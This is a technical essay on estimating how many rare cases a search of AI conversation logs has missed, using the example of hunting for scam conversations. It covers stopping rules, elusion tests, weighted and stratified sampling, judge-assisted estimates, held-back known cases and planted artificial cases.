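Legal teams often search until they seem to have found most of the relevant documents, then run an elusion test on a random sample of the documents they left out. If the sample is clean, they stop. Otherwise, they add it to the training data, search some more and test again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that this breaks the statistical guarantee, because each repeat gives the team another chance to draw a clean sample by luck.

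Suppose the scam search has missed 600 cases and further rounds find hardly any of them. Each sample of 500,000 has a 5% chance of containing none of the missed cases. If the company tests up to ten times with fresh samples, there is a 40% chance that at least one sample contains none. The company would then report 95% confidence that recall exceeds 50%, even though its procedure had a 40% chance of passing a search with recall of 50% or less.

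The bias also arises with a single sample if investigators keep checking it. Lewis and colleagues give an example in which every document is relevant and the target recall is 50%. A team draws ten documents at random before the review and stops once the review has reached five of them. This seems right, since five out of ten is 50%. But the average recall at that point is

½ × n/(n + 1) × (N + 1)/N

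where n is the sample size and N is the size of the collection. For ten documents from a large collection, this is about 45%. The team stops at the first moment when the estimate reaches 50%, and it often gets there a little early by chance.

Their remedy is to fix the stopping point in advance. Before the review, the team collects r relevant documents by random sampling and keeps them separate. It stops when the review has independently found j of them, where j is the smallest number for which

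Σ C(r, k) tᵏ (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 0.95

Here t is the target recall, C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from r, and the sum runs from k = 0 to j − 1. In words, a review with a recall of t would find fewer than j of the r documents at least 95% of the time. The team can check its progress as often as it likes because j doesn't change.

For a recall of 80%, the review must find 14 of 14 sampled documents, 28 of 30, or 380 of 457. Small samples take less work to collect but can make the review far longer, since it may have to continue until it finds one very unusual document. In tests on nine news topics, Lewis and colleagues repeated each review 100 times with different samples. For one topic, the longest review with 14 sampled documents took 14 times as much work as the longest with 30.

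Five random cases would be enough to show that recall is above 50% if the search found all of them, because a search with 50% recall would do so only 3% of the time. But collecting five cases at random from the example log takes about 500,000 labels on average, as many as the clean sample. The five seeds can't replace them, because they came from a complaint and a tip, not from random sampling. The company would also have to keep the new cases out of the search, although investigators would badly want to use them as seeds.

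A company that prefers elusion tests can still repeat them if it plans the repeats in advance. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari let investigators use the labels from a failed test to improve the search, but require fresh labels to certify the new version. One simple plan is to divide the 5% risk between the tests. With five tests at 1% each, every test needs a clean sample of about 770,000 conversations instead of 500,000.

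Testing several cutoffs for the same ranking needs no such penalty if investigators choose the cutoffs and the target in advance. They test the largest set of candidates first, say the top 100,000 records, then the top 50,000, then the top 20,000. They stop at the first failure and keep the last set that passed. A smaller set misses at least as many cases as a larger one, so the procedure can keep an inadequate set only if the first inadequate set passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

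### How well stopping rules work

Many reviewers use simpler rules. One is to estimate the total number of relevant documents from an initial random sample and stop after finding that many. *When to stop reviewing* gives an example in which 5 of 100 sampled studies are relevant, so the reviewers expect 500 in a collection of 10,000. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated how often this works for a collection of 20,000 documents with 500 relevant ones, an initial sample of 1,000 and a target recall of 95%. In 48% of cases, the estimate is too low and the review stops early. In 29%, it is so high that the reviewers read everything without finding enough relevant documents to stop. The rule meets the recall target and saves some work in only 23% of cases.

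In the example log, an initial sample of 3,000 would contain no cases 97% of the time, giving an estimate of zero. If it contained one, the estimate would be 33,000 cases, and the search would never end.

Another common rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) reports that with a limit of 50, recall was 53% or less in the worst 5% of reviews of some collections. Reviewers can't know the right limit without knowing how the relevant documents are distributed.

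Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's stopping rule switches from ranked reading to random draws from the unread documents. After drawing n documents and finding k relevant, reviewers calculate the probability of finding k or fewer if recall were still below the target. They use the hypergeometric distribution because the documents are drawn without replacement. They stop when the probability is below 5%. On past reviews, the method reduced reading by an average of 17%.

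*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) compared other rules on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests. The table combines these results.

| When the rule stops | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Total estimated from an initial sample | meets a 95% target and saves work in 23% of cases | Callaghan and Müller-Hansen |
| 50 irrelevant documents in a row | recall as low as 53% in the worst 5% of reviews | Callaghan and colleagues |
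| Sharp fall in the rate of new finds ("knee") | average recall 91%, 75% of documents left unread | Fletcher and Stevenson |
| Cutoff from a sample-based estimate of the total (SCAL) | average recall 98%, 60% left unread | Fletcher and Stevenson |
| All of three random relevant documents found | average recall 99.9%, 49% left unread | Fletcher and Stevenson |
| Random draws rule out recall below the target | stopped too early in about 5% of simulations, as intended | Callaghan and Müller-Hansen |

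The averages don't show how often a rule fails badly. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) observes that a lawyer whose own review fails will take little comfort from a tool that works well on average. The knee rule is also risky for the scam search, because the rate of new finds falls sharply once investigators have found all the parcel scams, even if rental scams remain elsewhere in the log.

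Many published reviews don't report how they decided when to stop screening. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software had excluded some records automatically. Of these, 57 didn't report a stopping rule, and only seven discussed possible bias or limitations.

Fletcher and Stevenson argue that reviewers often don't need high recall. Their rules end the search once the studies found so far are enough to decide whether a test's accuracy is above or below some threshold. For questions about false positives, one rule found only 31% of the relevant studies on average, but led to the same decision as the full evidence 97% of the time. For questions about the share of patients a test detects, it found 42% and led to the same decision 93% of the time.

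The company in the example could also ask an easier question. It can already tell from the 600 confirmed cases that the failure happened more than 500 times. To show that there are fewer than 5,000 cases in total, it has to rule out 4,400 missed ones, which takes a clean sample of about 68,000. If the remainder contains 400 cases, a sample of that size would be clean 76% of the time. This bound proves a recall of only 12%, but it may be all an engineer needs to decide how urgent a fix is.

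### Reviews that use language models

Language models have made screening faster, but reviewers still need random samples to find out what the models missed. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a law firm's test of a generative AI tool on 45,004 documents about opioids. An expert read 1,000 random documents and judged 73 relevant. On those 73, the AI tool had a recall of 88% (95% interval 78% to 94%), and an older machine-learning tool had a recall of 64% (52% to 75%). Both estimates were uncertain by about ten points either way after a thousand labels, even though one document in 14 was relevant.

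The difference between the tools depended mostly on who checked the results. The law firm had counted a document for the older tool only if junior lawyers also accepted it, but had not applied this check to the AI tool. When Cormack and Grossman applied the check to both, recall was 64% for the older tool and 60% for the AI tool. Without the check on either tool, recall was 97% and 88%. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, which limited the recall of any tool whose results they checked. In a log search, the same reviewers should therefore apply the same policy to the candidates and to the sample from the remainder. Otherwise, the estimate will mix missed cases with disagreements about what counts as a case.

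*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of AI benchmarks, used an automated process that rejected 980,323 records at one stage, and finally kept 14,767 papers. Its author checked 200 of the rejected records and found none that belonged. Any single rejected record is therefore unlikely to belong, but by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of them still could. That is about 14,700 papers, nearly as many as the survey kept. This calculation is only a rough guide because the sample was stratified, and the survey presents the counts as sample results without estimating a total.

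*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on software testing, used Claude Opus 4.8 to screen 2,245 records. People then checked every record the model had kept and a sample of those it had excluded. They found one relevant record in the sample of exclusions, and the model's recall on the checked records was 99.1%. Its recall on the whole collection was probably lower, because the unchecked exclusions may include more relevant records. If people had checked one exclusion in ten, for example, the best estimate would be about ten missed records in total.

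Researchers who compare several screening methods still need to sample the records that all of them reject. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared four workflows, but nobody checked the full text of the 209 records that all four had rejected. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of these. On a second look, 11 were clearly irrelevant, but the other two should have been read in full. Any relevant papers among the 209 would have lowered the recall of every workflow.

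*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) recommends validating a language model on a random sample, reporting confidence intervals and deciding in advance how much lost evidence is acceptable. A company searching its log would also benefit from setting this limit in advance, because it would learn before labelling anything that a sample of 3,000 is too small to check whether the search meets any useful limit.

### Why documents are easier than logs

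All these methods work better in document review because relevant documents are much more common there. The table shows how many randomly chosen records a reviewer must label, on average, to find one relevant record and to find the 14 that Lewis and colleagues' rule requires to certify 80% recall.

| Collection | Prevalence | Labels per relevant record | Labels for 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid documents | 7.3% | 14 | 190 |
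| News topic E12 | 3% | 33 | 470 |
| Legal search tests on emails, 2009 (median) | 0.6% | 170 | 2,300 |
| News articles about Algeria | 0.24% | 410 | 5,700 |
| Example log | 0.001% | 100,000 | 1,400,000 |

Lewis and colleagues call prevalences of 1% to 3% typical or even low for legal work. For the Algeria topic, they found collecting random examples already took so much effort that the smallest possible sample minimized total effort. Cases in the example log are more than 200 times rarer.

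Better classifiers don't close this gap. Even if a classifier ranked all 1,000 scams at the top, investigators would still need to draw about 300,000 random samples from the rest, and find no scams among them, to show that they had missed fewer than 1,000 others.

The company can reduce the number of labels by making a narrower claim. Suppose a million conversations in the log mention a payment, a gift card or a bank account, and the company estimates recall only for scams among these. If all 1,000 cases and all 20,000 candidates are in this group, the remainder shrinks to 980,000 conversations. About 4,900 random draws containing no scams would show a recall above 50%, and about 80,000 labels would give an 80% chance of showing it. Labeling that many is realistic, especially if a judge does the first reading. But the estimate would exclude scams that mention none of these things, such as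 a request for "the usual amount by Friday", and extending it to the other 99 million conversations would take another sample of about half a million.

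## Weighted sampling when cases are extremely rare

Sampling likely cases more heavily, then correcting for the uneven sampling, can reduce the number of labels an estimate needs. The correction uses each sampled record's inclusion probability, the chance that the sample would include it.

Large platforms use weighted sampling to measure rare content. Meta samples more heavily from the parts of its service where violations are more common. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues draw a daily sample that favours content with high risk scores. In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

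### Weighting by inclusion probability

Let yᵢ be 1 if record i is a case and 0 if it isn't, and let πᵢ be its inclusion probability. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the number of cases, M, is

M̂ = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the sampled records. A case with a 2% chance of selection counts as 50 cases, because the sample will include only about one in 50 cases like it.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals the true total, M. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the sample includes record i and 0 otherwise. Then M̂ is the sum of Iᵢyᵢ/πᵢ over every record in the collection. The average value of Iᵢ is πᵢ, which cancels the πᵢ in the denominator and leaves the sum of yᵢ, which is M. The estimate is unbiased for any set of known probabilities, as long as every case has some chance of selection.

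The scores used to set the probabilities can therefore be poor without biasing the estimate. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made their risk score much worse at separating violations from other content. The bias stayed below 0.3%, but the confidence interval became 63% wider.

If the sample includes or omits each record independently, the variance of the estimate is

Var(M̂) = Σ yᵢ (1/πᵢ − 1)

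where the sum runs over the whole collection. Each Iᵢ has variance πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and dividing by πᵢ² gives 1/πᵢ − 1. Records that are not cases add nothing. When the probabilities are small, the variance is close to the sum of the weights 1/πᵢ of all the cases, including those outside the sample. The company sees only the cases it has drawn, so it can badly underestimate this sum.

### Splitting the remainder in two

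The search in the example found 600 scams and left 400 among 99.98 million unread conversations. Suppose that 360 of the 400 are in the next million conversations in the ranking, and the other 40 are scattered among the remaining 98.98 million. The company can label 40,000 conversations.

In stratified sampling, investigators divide the records into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. If stratum h has N_h records, and a sample of n_h contains k_h cases, the estimated total number of cases is the sum of N_h × k_h / n_h over all strata. This is Horvitz–Thompson weighting with the same inclusion probability, n_h/N_h, for every record in stratum h.

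Suppose investigators label 20,000 conversations in each part. The sample from the top million would contain about seven scams, each with a weight of 50, so the estimate for that part would be near 360. The sample from the large part has a 99.2% chance of containing no scams, which would make its estimate zero. The company would then report about 360 missed cases, with a standard error of about 134 (the square root of 360 × 50).

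The true standard error is about 465, because each of the 40 scams in the large part has a weight of 4,949. In the 0.8% of samples that include one of them, the estimate jumps to about 5,300. These rare overestimates bring the average estimate up to 400. A typical sample gives an estimate that is too low and a standard error that is far too small.

By the rule of three, the large part could still contain about 15,000 scams even though its sample contained none, in which case recall would be below 4%. To get a valid 95% limit on both parts together, the company can accept a 2.5% risk of error in each. The upper limits are then about 720 scams in the top million, where the sample contained seven, and about 18,000 elsewhere. The company could claim only that recall is above 3%.

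*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes the same problem in measuring rule-breaking videos on YouTube. In a simulated example with 1,000 labels, samples with no violations in the low-risk group gave standard errors that were 40% too small on average. Liu recommends stratified Wilson intervals, which add a small imaginary count to each stratum so that finding no violations in a sample doesn't imply certainty. In a simulation with five strata, ordinary intervals based on a bell curve performed poorly until the sample size reached about 100,000.

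Document reviewers have also used Horvitz–Thompson weighting. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) reports that it gave more accurate estimates of prevalence than uniform sampling. Some stopping rules also add the variance to the estimate as a safety margin. In the scam search, that margin would offer little protection, because the variance calculated from the sample would leave out the large part.

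### The best split of labels

If stratum h contains K_h cases, its contribution to the variance is about N_h K_h / n_h. Adding one label reduces this by about N_h K_h / n_h². The best split makes that reduction the same in every stratum, since otherwise moving a label would help. It follows that

n_h ∝ √(N_h K_h)

This is the rare-case form of Neyman allocation, which in general makes n_h proportional to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of its labels.

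For the top million, √(1,000,000 × 360) is about 19,000, and for the large part, √(98,980,000 × 40) is about 63,000. The large part should therefore get about 77% of the labels, although it contains only 10% of the missed cases. The table compares this split with other ways of using 40,000 labels. The last column assumes the sample from the large part contains no cases.

| Split | Labels in top million | Labels in large part | True standard error | Cases still possible in large part |
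|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 400 | 39,600 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| In proportion to cases | 36,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 74,000 |
| Equal | 20,000 | 20,000 | 465 | 15,000 |
| Best | 9,300 | 30,700 | 410 | 9,700 |

Splitting the labels between the parts of the log in proportion to the number of cases in each gives the same standard error as plain random sampling. It finds about 13 cases on average, compared with 0.16 for random sampling, but so few labels go to the large part that each case found there has a weight of nearly 25,000. The number of cases in a sample is therefore a poor measure of the estimate's precision.

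To calculate the best split, the company has to guess how many cases each part contains. The square root makes a bad guess less harmful. If the company guessed that the large part held 4 cases, it would put about half of its labels there. If it guessed 400, it would put 91% there. Either guess would raise the standard error from 410 to about 460. But if the company guessed zero, it would take no labels from the large part and could never discover the mistake.

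The same square-root rule works for individual records. Liu shows that the variance is smallest when a record's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its probability of being a case. A record 100 times as likely to be a case should therefore have only 10 times the chance of selection. Combining this kind of sampling, called importance sampling, with stratification more than tripled the number of violations in YouTube's samples and made the confidence interval over 30% narrower.

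Dobi and colleagues tested how strongly to favour high-scoring items in a simulated population where 0.5% of items were violations. They weighted sampling by the risk score raised to a power γ and used 10,000 labels in each sample. Compared with ignoring the score, γ = 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, and γ = 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. With γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ = 1. They recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

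A mistaken label in the large part can ruin the estimate. With 20,000 labels there, one innocent conversation marked as a scam adds 4,949 to the estimated number of scams. A judge that wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000 would make about two such mistakes, so a person should check every positive from that part. When Pinterest's measured rate jumps, its team labels the same sample again and sends the most influential positives to policy specialists.

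The company should also wait to estimate the rate until reviewers have labelled nearly all of the sample. Liu notes that reviewers may read high-scoring items first. Averaging over only the finished reviews would then bias the result. Calculating the rate separately within each score group removes this bias if, among items with similar scores, violations are no more likely than others to be left unread.

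### Why recall needs extra care

The company wants to estimate recall, C/(C + M), but an unbiased estimate of M doesn't give an unbiased estimate of recall. With the equal split, the true recall is 60% but the estimates average about 63%, because underestimating M raises the estimated recall more than overestimating M by the same amount lowers it.

If the company samples the candidates as well as the remainder, it has to estimate both C and M. The errors partly cancel, because a found case adds to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The standard approximation for the variance of a ratio gives

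Var(R̂) ≈ (1/T²) Σ (fᵢ − R)² (1/πᵢ − 1)

where the sum runs over all the cases, T is their total number, R is the recall, and fᵢ is 1 for a case that the search found and 0 for one it missed. At a recall of 60%, (fᵢ − R)² is 0.16 for a found case and 0.36 for a missed one. A missed case therefore adds 2.25 times as much variance as a found case with the same inclusion probability.

In the example, reviewers read every candidate, so the found cases have an inclusion probability of 1 and add no sampling error. The standard error of recall is 28 percentage points with the equal split and 25 with the best split. Reducing it to five points would take about 910,000 labels with the best split, compared with 5.4 million for a plain random sample of the remainder.

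Even that standard error would be misleading. About 700,000 of the 910,000 labels would go to the large part, and the sample from there would still have a three-in-four chance of containing no scams. If it contained none, the company would estimate zero scams in the large part, but the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 420.

### Learning where to sample

Marchant and Rubinstein adjust the sampling probabilities as labels arrive, using adaptive importance sampling. Their method has five steps:

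1. Divide the records into groups by classifier score and use the scores as a first guess at how common cases are in each group.
2. Calculate the sampling probabilities that would minimise the variance if the guess were right.
3. Draw and label a small batch, storing each record's weight under the probabilities used for that batch.
4. Update the guess with the new labels and return to step 2.
5. When the budget runs out, calculate the estimate from all the weighted labels.

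The stored weights keep the method valid even though earlier labels affect later choices. For recall, their general formula for the best probabilities reduces to

q(x) ∝ |f(x) − R| × √P(case | x)

where f(x) is 1 if the search found record x and 0 if it didn't. This is the square-root rule with an adjustment for the ratio. At a recall of 60%, an unfound record gets 1.5 times the chance of a found one that is equally likely to be a case. The recall in the formula is unknown, so the method uses its latest estimate.

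A statistical model estimates how common cases are in each of 256 score groups. In one version, each group's estimate also uses information from neighbouring groups, to compensate when a group has few labels.

Marchant and Rubinstein tested the method on seven datasets of 20,000 to 676,000 items, including pairs of product listings and credit card transactions. They estimated each classifier's F1 score from 2,000 labels and repeated every experiment 1,000 times. The adaptive method was best or tied for best on all but one dataset. On a dataset with one matching pair per 1,075 others, random sampling had at least ten times the squared error, so it would need roughly ten times as many labels for the same accuracy. Adapting helped little when the classifier's original scores were accurate.

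The rarest cases in these tests occurred at a rate of about one in 3,400, 30 times the rate of the scams. The method also assumes that the labels are correct, and the theory behind its confidence intervals applies only to large samples. If sampling never finds a case in the large part, the model relies only on its initial guess and negative labels.

*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) focuses on budgets of fewer than 300 labels. Its method also alternates between labelling and updating, but it first calibrates the classifier's scores, so that a score of 0.2 means about a 20% chance of being a positive. The calibration uses isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. The first batch has 10 labels, and each later batch is twice as large as the one before.

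The researchers tested image classifiers on about a million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 categories, each containing roughly one picture in 1,000. With fewer than 100 labels per category, the mean squared error of the estimated F1 score was below 0.01, or a typical error of less than 0.1. By their estimate, even a random set of 50,000 labelled pictures would leave a standard error of about 0.055. They also found that labels chosen to test one classifier worked fairly well for testing others. A company could reuse one weighted sample in the same way to compare several searches.

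The method achieves this partly by ignoring most of the data. In round i, it samples only from the highest-scoring 3(i + 1) × P records, where P is the number the classifier marked as positive. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this adds bias, because it can leave out positives the classifier missed, but in their tests the reduction in variance mattered far more.

This restriction makes the method unsuitable for estimating the recall of the scam search. With 20,000 candidates, it would have used 310 labels by the end of round five and sampled only from the top 360,000 conversations. It wouldn't cover all of the next million until round 16, after more than 300,000 labels. Until then, the 40 scams in the large part couldn't be selected, and the estimated recall would be too high.

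### When a judge has scored every record

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's verdicts on every record with a smaller sample of human labels. If f(xᵢ) is the judge's verdict or score for record i, the estimate is

M̂ = Σ f(xᵢ) + Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / πᵢ

The first sum is the judge's count over the whole remainder. The second, taken over only the human-labelled sample, corrects for the judge's errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) uses this formula for averages. Setting every f(xᵢ) to zero gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

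For a fixed log, the variance is

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² (1/πᵢ − 1)

so the judge's errors now determine the uncertainty. The correction helps if the judge makes fewer errors than there are cases, but with very rare cases even an excellent judge may not.

Suppose a judge reads the whole remainder, catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 10,000. It flags 360 of the 400 missed scams, not necessarily the 360 that rank highest, and about 10,000 innocent conversations. With 40,000 human labels spread evenly, the standard error is about 5,000 if the formula uses the judge's verdicts and 1,000 if it ignores them. Using the verdicts gives a larger error because the judge makes more than 10,000 mistakes, while there are only 400 missed scams.

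Calibrating the judge removes most of this harm. About 3.5% of the flagged conversations are scams, so the company can set f to 0.035 for those and almost zero for the rest. The standard error is then about 980, only slightly lower than without the judge.

The judge is more useful for deciding what people should read. If they read all 10,360 flagged conversations and draw the other 29,640 labels from the unflagged ones, the standard error falls to about 370. The company will want to read every flagged conversation because one in 29 is a scam, although labeling only about 1,200 of them and more of the unflagged ones would give the most precise estimate. The 40 scams that the judge missed are still hard to count, because finding no scams in 29,640 unflagged conversations would not rule out about 10,000 missed scams.

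Liu, Zou and colleagues found the same pattern in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) when estimating how often people approved of AI answers. They divided the answers into ten strata by an automatic judge's score and sampled each stratum in proportion to its size. Adding the best possible linear correction to these estimates reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%, because the strata already used most of the information in the scores.

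Based on these results, they recommend starting with proportional sampling and no correction. That suits their data, in which the outcomes were fairly common and the largest collection had 2,870 items. For the scams, proportional sampling is no better than a plain random sample, so unequal allocation is worth the extra effort.

### Estimating rare failures in stages

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure by multiplying the conditional probabilities of a series of less rare events. If each event has a 10% chance given the one before, five stages give a probability of one in 100,000. The method defines these events by how close a record's embedding is to known failures, and generates new samples at each stage. On images of handwritten digits, its average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of an older method of this kind.

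A company searching a log gains little from this, because it can count how many stored vectors pass any similarity cutoff. It still has to convert that count into a number of cases. For jailbreaks, Wang and colleagues multiply the probability of passing the cutoff by precision and divide by recall, both measured on labelled data. The company can't do the same in the scam search, because recall is what it is trying to find out.

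### Cases with almost no chance of selection

Weighted sampling works worst when the classifier gives near-zero scores to a group that does contain cases. Suppose the 40 scams in the large part are written in a language that the classifier handles badly, and each has a one in 10 million chance of selection. The standard error is then about 20,000, but only one sample in 250,000 would contain any of these scams. Every other sample would give a low estimate, and nothing in it would reveal the error. If the chance of selection were exactly zero, the estimate would also be biased, because no sample could include these scams.

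Liu warns that if an earlier sample found no violations in a score group, the estimated rate for that group may be zero, so later samples will never include it. Scammers can make this blind spot worse by changing their methods until the classifier gives them low scores.

Overconfident judges cause similar problems. In one of Liu, Zou and colleagues' tests, the judge rated the answers in the top stratum as almost certain to be well supported by their sources, so the allocation rule cut that stratum's quota from 25 labels to 5. People labeled 23% of those answers unsupported, and the mean squared error of the overall estimate rose by 72%. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme reduced the error in 20 of 27 tests.

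The usual defence is to mix the model's sampling probabilities with uniform ones, which puts a floor under them all:

πᵢ = (1 − λ) × πᵢ(model) + λ × n/N

If a share λ of the n labels is drawn uniformly at random from all N records and the rest by weighted sampling, no record can have a weight above N/(λn). Zrnic and Candès's *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses such a mixture because a near-zero uncertainty estimate can make the variance very large when the model is wrong.

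With 40,000 labels and λ = 0.25, investigators would label 10,000 conversations drawn evenly from the remainder, and no conversation could have a weight above about 10,000. The 40 badly scored scams would then add no more than about 630 to the standard error, instead of 20,000. This leaves only 30,000 labels to allocate using the model's scores, which raises the standard error for the cases it ranks well by up to 15%.

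Researchers disagree about how large λ should be. Liu suggests a value between 0.1 and 0.5. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) reports a simulation in which the best uniform share for sampling by model uncertainty had a median of 0.75. The paper's own method needed little uniform sampling. A company that doubts its scores should choose a high value.

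Li and colleagues choose the mixture from the data, allowing for inaccurate estimates of the model's errors. In tests on survey and text data, their method was almost never worse than uniform sampling or sampling by model uncertainty. A geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of adding them, worked best. It raises very small probabilities but leaves zero probabilities unchanged, so a company using it would still need to set a separate minimum probability.

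Liu, Zou and colleagues compared an adapted version of this method with simpler alternatives on 19 question-answering systems. The adapted version beat its own uniform-sampling control for 18 systems, but beat proportional sampling within score strata for only four.

A floor prevents enormous weights, but it doesn't make the hidden scams easy to find. The 10,000 evenly drawn labels would have only a 0.4% chance of including any of the 40, and finding none would still be consistent with about 30,000 such cases. If the scores can't distinguish these scams from innocent conversations, the company can only look for them by plain random sampling.

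## Testing recall with known cases and independent searches

Estimating recall from random samples can take hundreds of thousands of labels. Holding back known cases, planting artificial ones, and comparing the results of separate searches all take far fewer. But each of these methods relies on an assumption, and usually overestimates recall when that assumption is false.

### Holding back known cases

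The company can leave some known cases out of its search queries and count how many the search still finds. If the search is as likely to find a held-back case as any other case in the logs, the share of held-back cases it finds is an estimate of its recall. The estimate is very rough when few cases are held back.

| Held-back cases | 95% range for recall if the search finds 60% of them | Recall shown to exceed if it finds them all |
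|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% to 95% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% to 88% | 74% |
| 30 | 41% to 77% | 90% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 97% |

With only five seeds, the company can hide them one at a time, but it must repeat the labelling rounds for each one. If it reuses labels from the full search, the classifier will already have learned from records near the hidden seed.

Seeds from the same source also tend to resemble each other. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 scams use stories like those in the seeds, and the search finds 90% of them but only 30% of the other 500. Its recall is then 60%. If nine in ten held-back cases use similar stories, the search will find 84% of the held-back cases on average. Holding back more cases from that source would make the company more confident in the 84% estimate without bringing it closer to the true 60%.

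People who search for medical studies call the share of known items that a search finds "relative recall". Lagisz, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings*, recommend collecting the known items before designing the search, from many sources other than the databases to be searched. They warn that nobody can check whether the items are representative without knowing all the relevant studies. Only one of 100 recent systematic reviews and one of 100 review protocols reported testing their searches against known items.

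With enough known items, the test can also show where a search performs poorly. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested search filters on 1,456 clinical trials that earlier reviews had included. The best filter found 98% of them, including every trial in 86 of the 105 reviews. But it missed ten trials in a single review, which the overall rate doesn't show.

Drawing the known cases at random removes the bias. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) tested a rule that holds back ten randomly drawn relevant documents and stops the review once it has found all ten again. Recall reached 70% in 97% of runs but 95% in only 48%, about what you would expect from the table. In the example log, finding ten cases by random sampling would take a million labels on average.

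Reports that arrive after the search has started provide test cases with much less work. If victims report 30 more scams from the period covered and the search has already found 18 of them, estimated recall is 60%, with a range of 41% to 77%. Anthropic noticed its missed transcripts in a similar way, while gathering material for METR. Later reports still overrepresent the kinds of scam that victims notice, so the estimate will probably be too high.

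### Planting cases in the log

The company can also write artificial cases, add them to a copy of the log and see how many the search finds. Mills proposed this for software in 1972, according to Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. He suggested adding artificial defects to a program before testing it. The estimated number of real cases is

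N̂ = real cases found × planted cases / planted cases found

Suppose the logs contain 1,000 real scams and the search finds 600 of them. If it also finds 120 of 200 planted scams, estimated recall is 60% and the estimated total is 1,000, both of which are correct. If the planted scams are easier to find and the search finds 160 of them, estimated recall rises to 80% and the estimated total falls to 750. Planting 2,000 scams instead of 200 would reduce the margin of error on recall from about 5.5 percentage points to 1.8, but the estimate would still be around 80%.

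Planted software bugs seem to be too easy to find. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt and Fasano, 2022) describes a test of eight fuzzers, tools that look for bugs by feeding programs unusual inputs. The fuzzers used over 80 years of processor time on 20 programs and found none of the 50 known natural bugs. The planted bugs were significantly easier to find, so recall estimated from them would have been far too high. This was apparently because the planted bugs lay in different places relative to the main path that fuzzers discover through a program.

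A language model asked to write a scam conversation may produce an obvious one. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) describes adding variety by having a model write harmful comments as different personas. Human annotators distinguished the harmful comments from harmless ones with 89% accuracy, or 96% by majority vote. This is evidence that the labels are correct, but comments that people recognise so easily may also be easy for a search to find.

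Simulated users also write differently from real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that only 1% of messages from a simulator based on GPT-4o were short, compared with 29% of messages from people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions such as "please" in 39% of simulated messages and 20% of human ones. Simulators seldom write short, blunt messages like a real scammer's "make it sound more urgent."

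Using several different models as writers helps. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users. They had a language model describe how each user behaved, then embedded and clustered the descriptions. They measured how differently the real and simulated conversations were spread across the clusters, on a scale where 0 means no difference. For writing tasks, two groups of real users differed by 0.02, while users simulated by GPT-5.4 differed from real users by 0.48.

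Most of the simulators behaved similarly, so adding more of them won't necessarily add variety. Combining two simulators with different habits matched real users more closely than using either alone. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, the gaps between real and simulated users looked small because both were discussing the same things. A company that checks its planted scams with ordinary embeddings could therefore mistake them for realistic ones.

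To get varied cases, the company can list the languages, stories and conversation lengths it wants, then divide the writing among several models and people who haven't seen the seeds. It should insert some of the harmful turns at different points in real, harmless conversations, to test whether the search can find one bad turn in a conversation about holidays. Recall for each kind of scam is more useful than one overall figure, which would depend on the company's guess about how common each kind is.

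The embedding model may also treat text written by language models differently. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 models on 14 collections that paired human passages with machine-written versions. The five models trained mainly on labelled search results favoured the machine-written versions in nearly every test, while general-purpose embedding models gave mixed results. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found that one model, Contriever, favoured human text before training on labelled search results and machine-written text afterwards.

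Planted scams could therefore rank too high or too low, depending on the embedding model. The company can check this by having a language model rewrite the user's messages in some confirmed scams, then comparing the new scores with the old ones.

During the search, planted cases must not become seeds or training examples. Otherwise, finding one will lead the classifier to others by the same writer, and recall on planted cases will rise without any improvement on real ones. The company should keep a separate list of the planted cases so that it can remove them from the final count.

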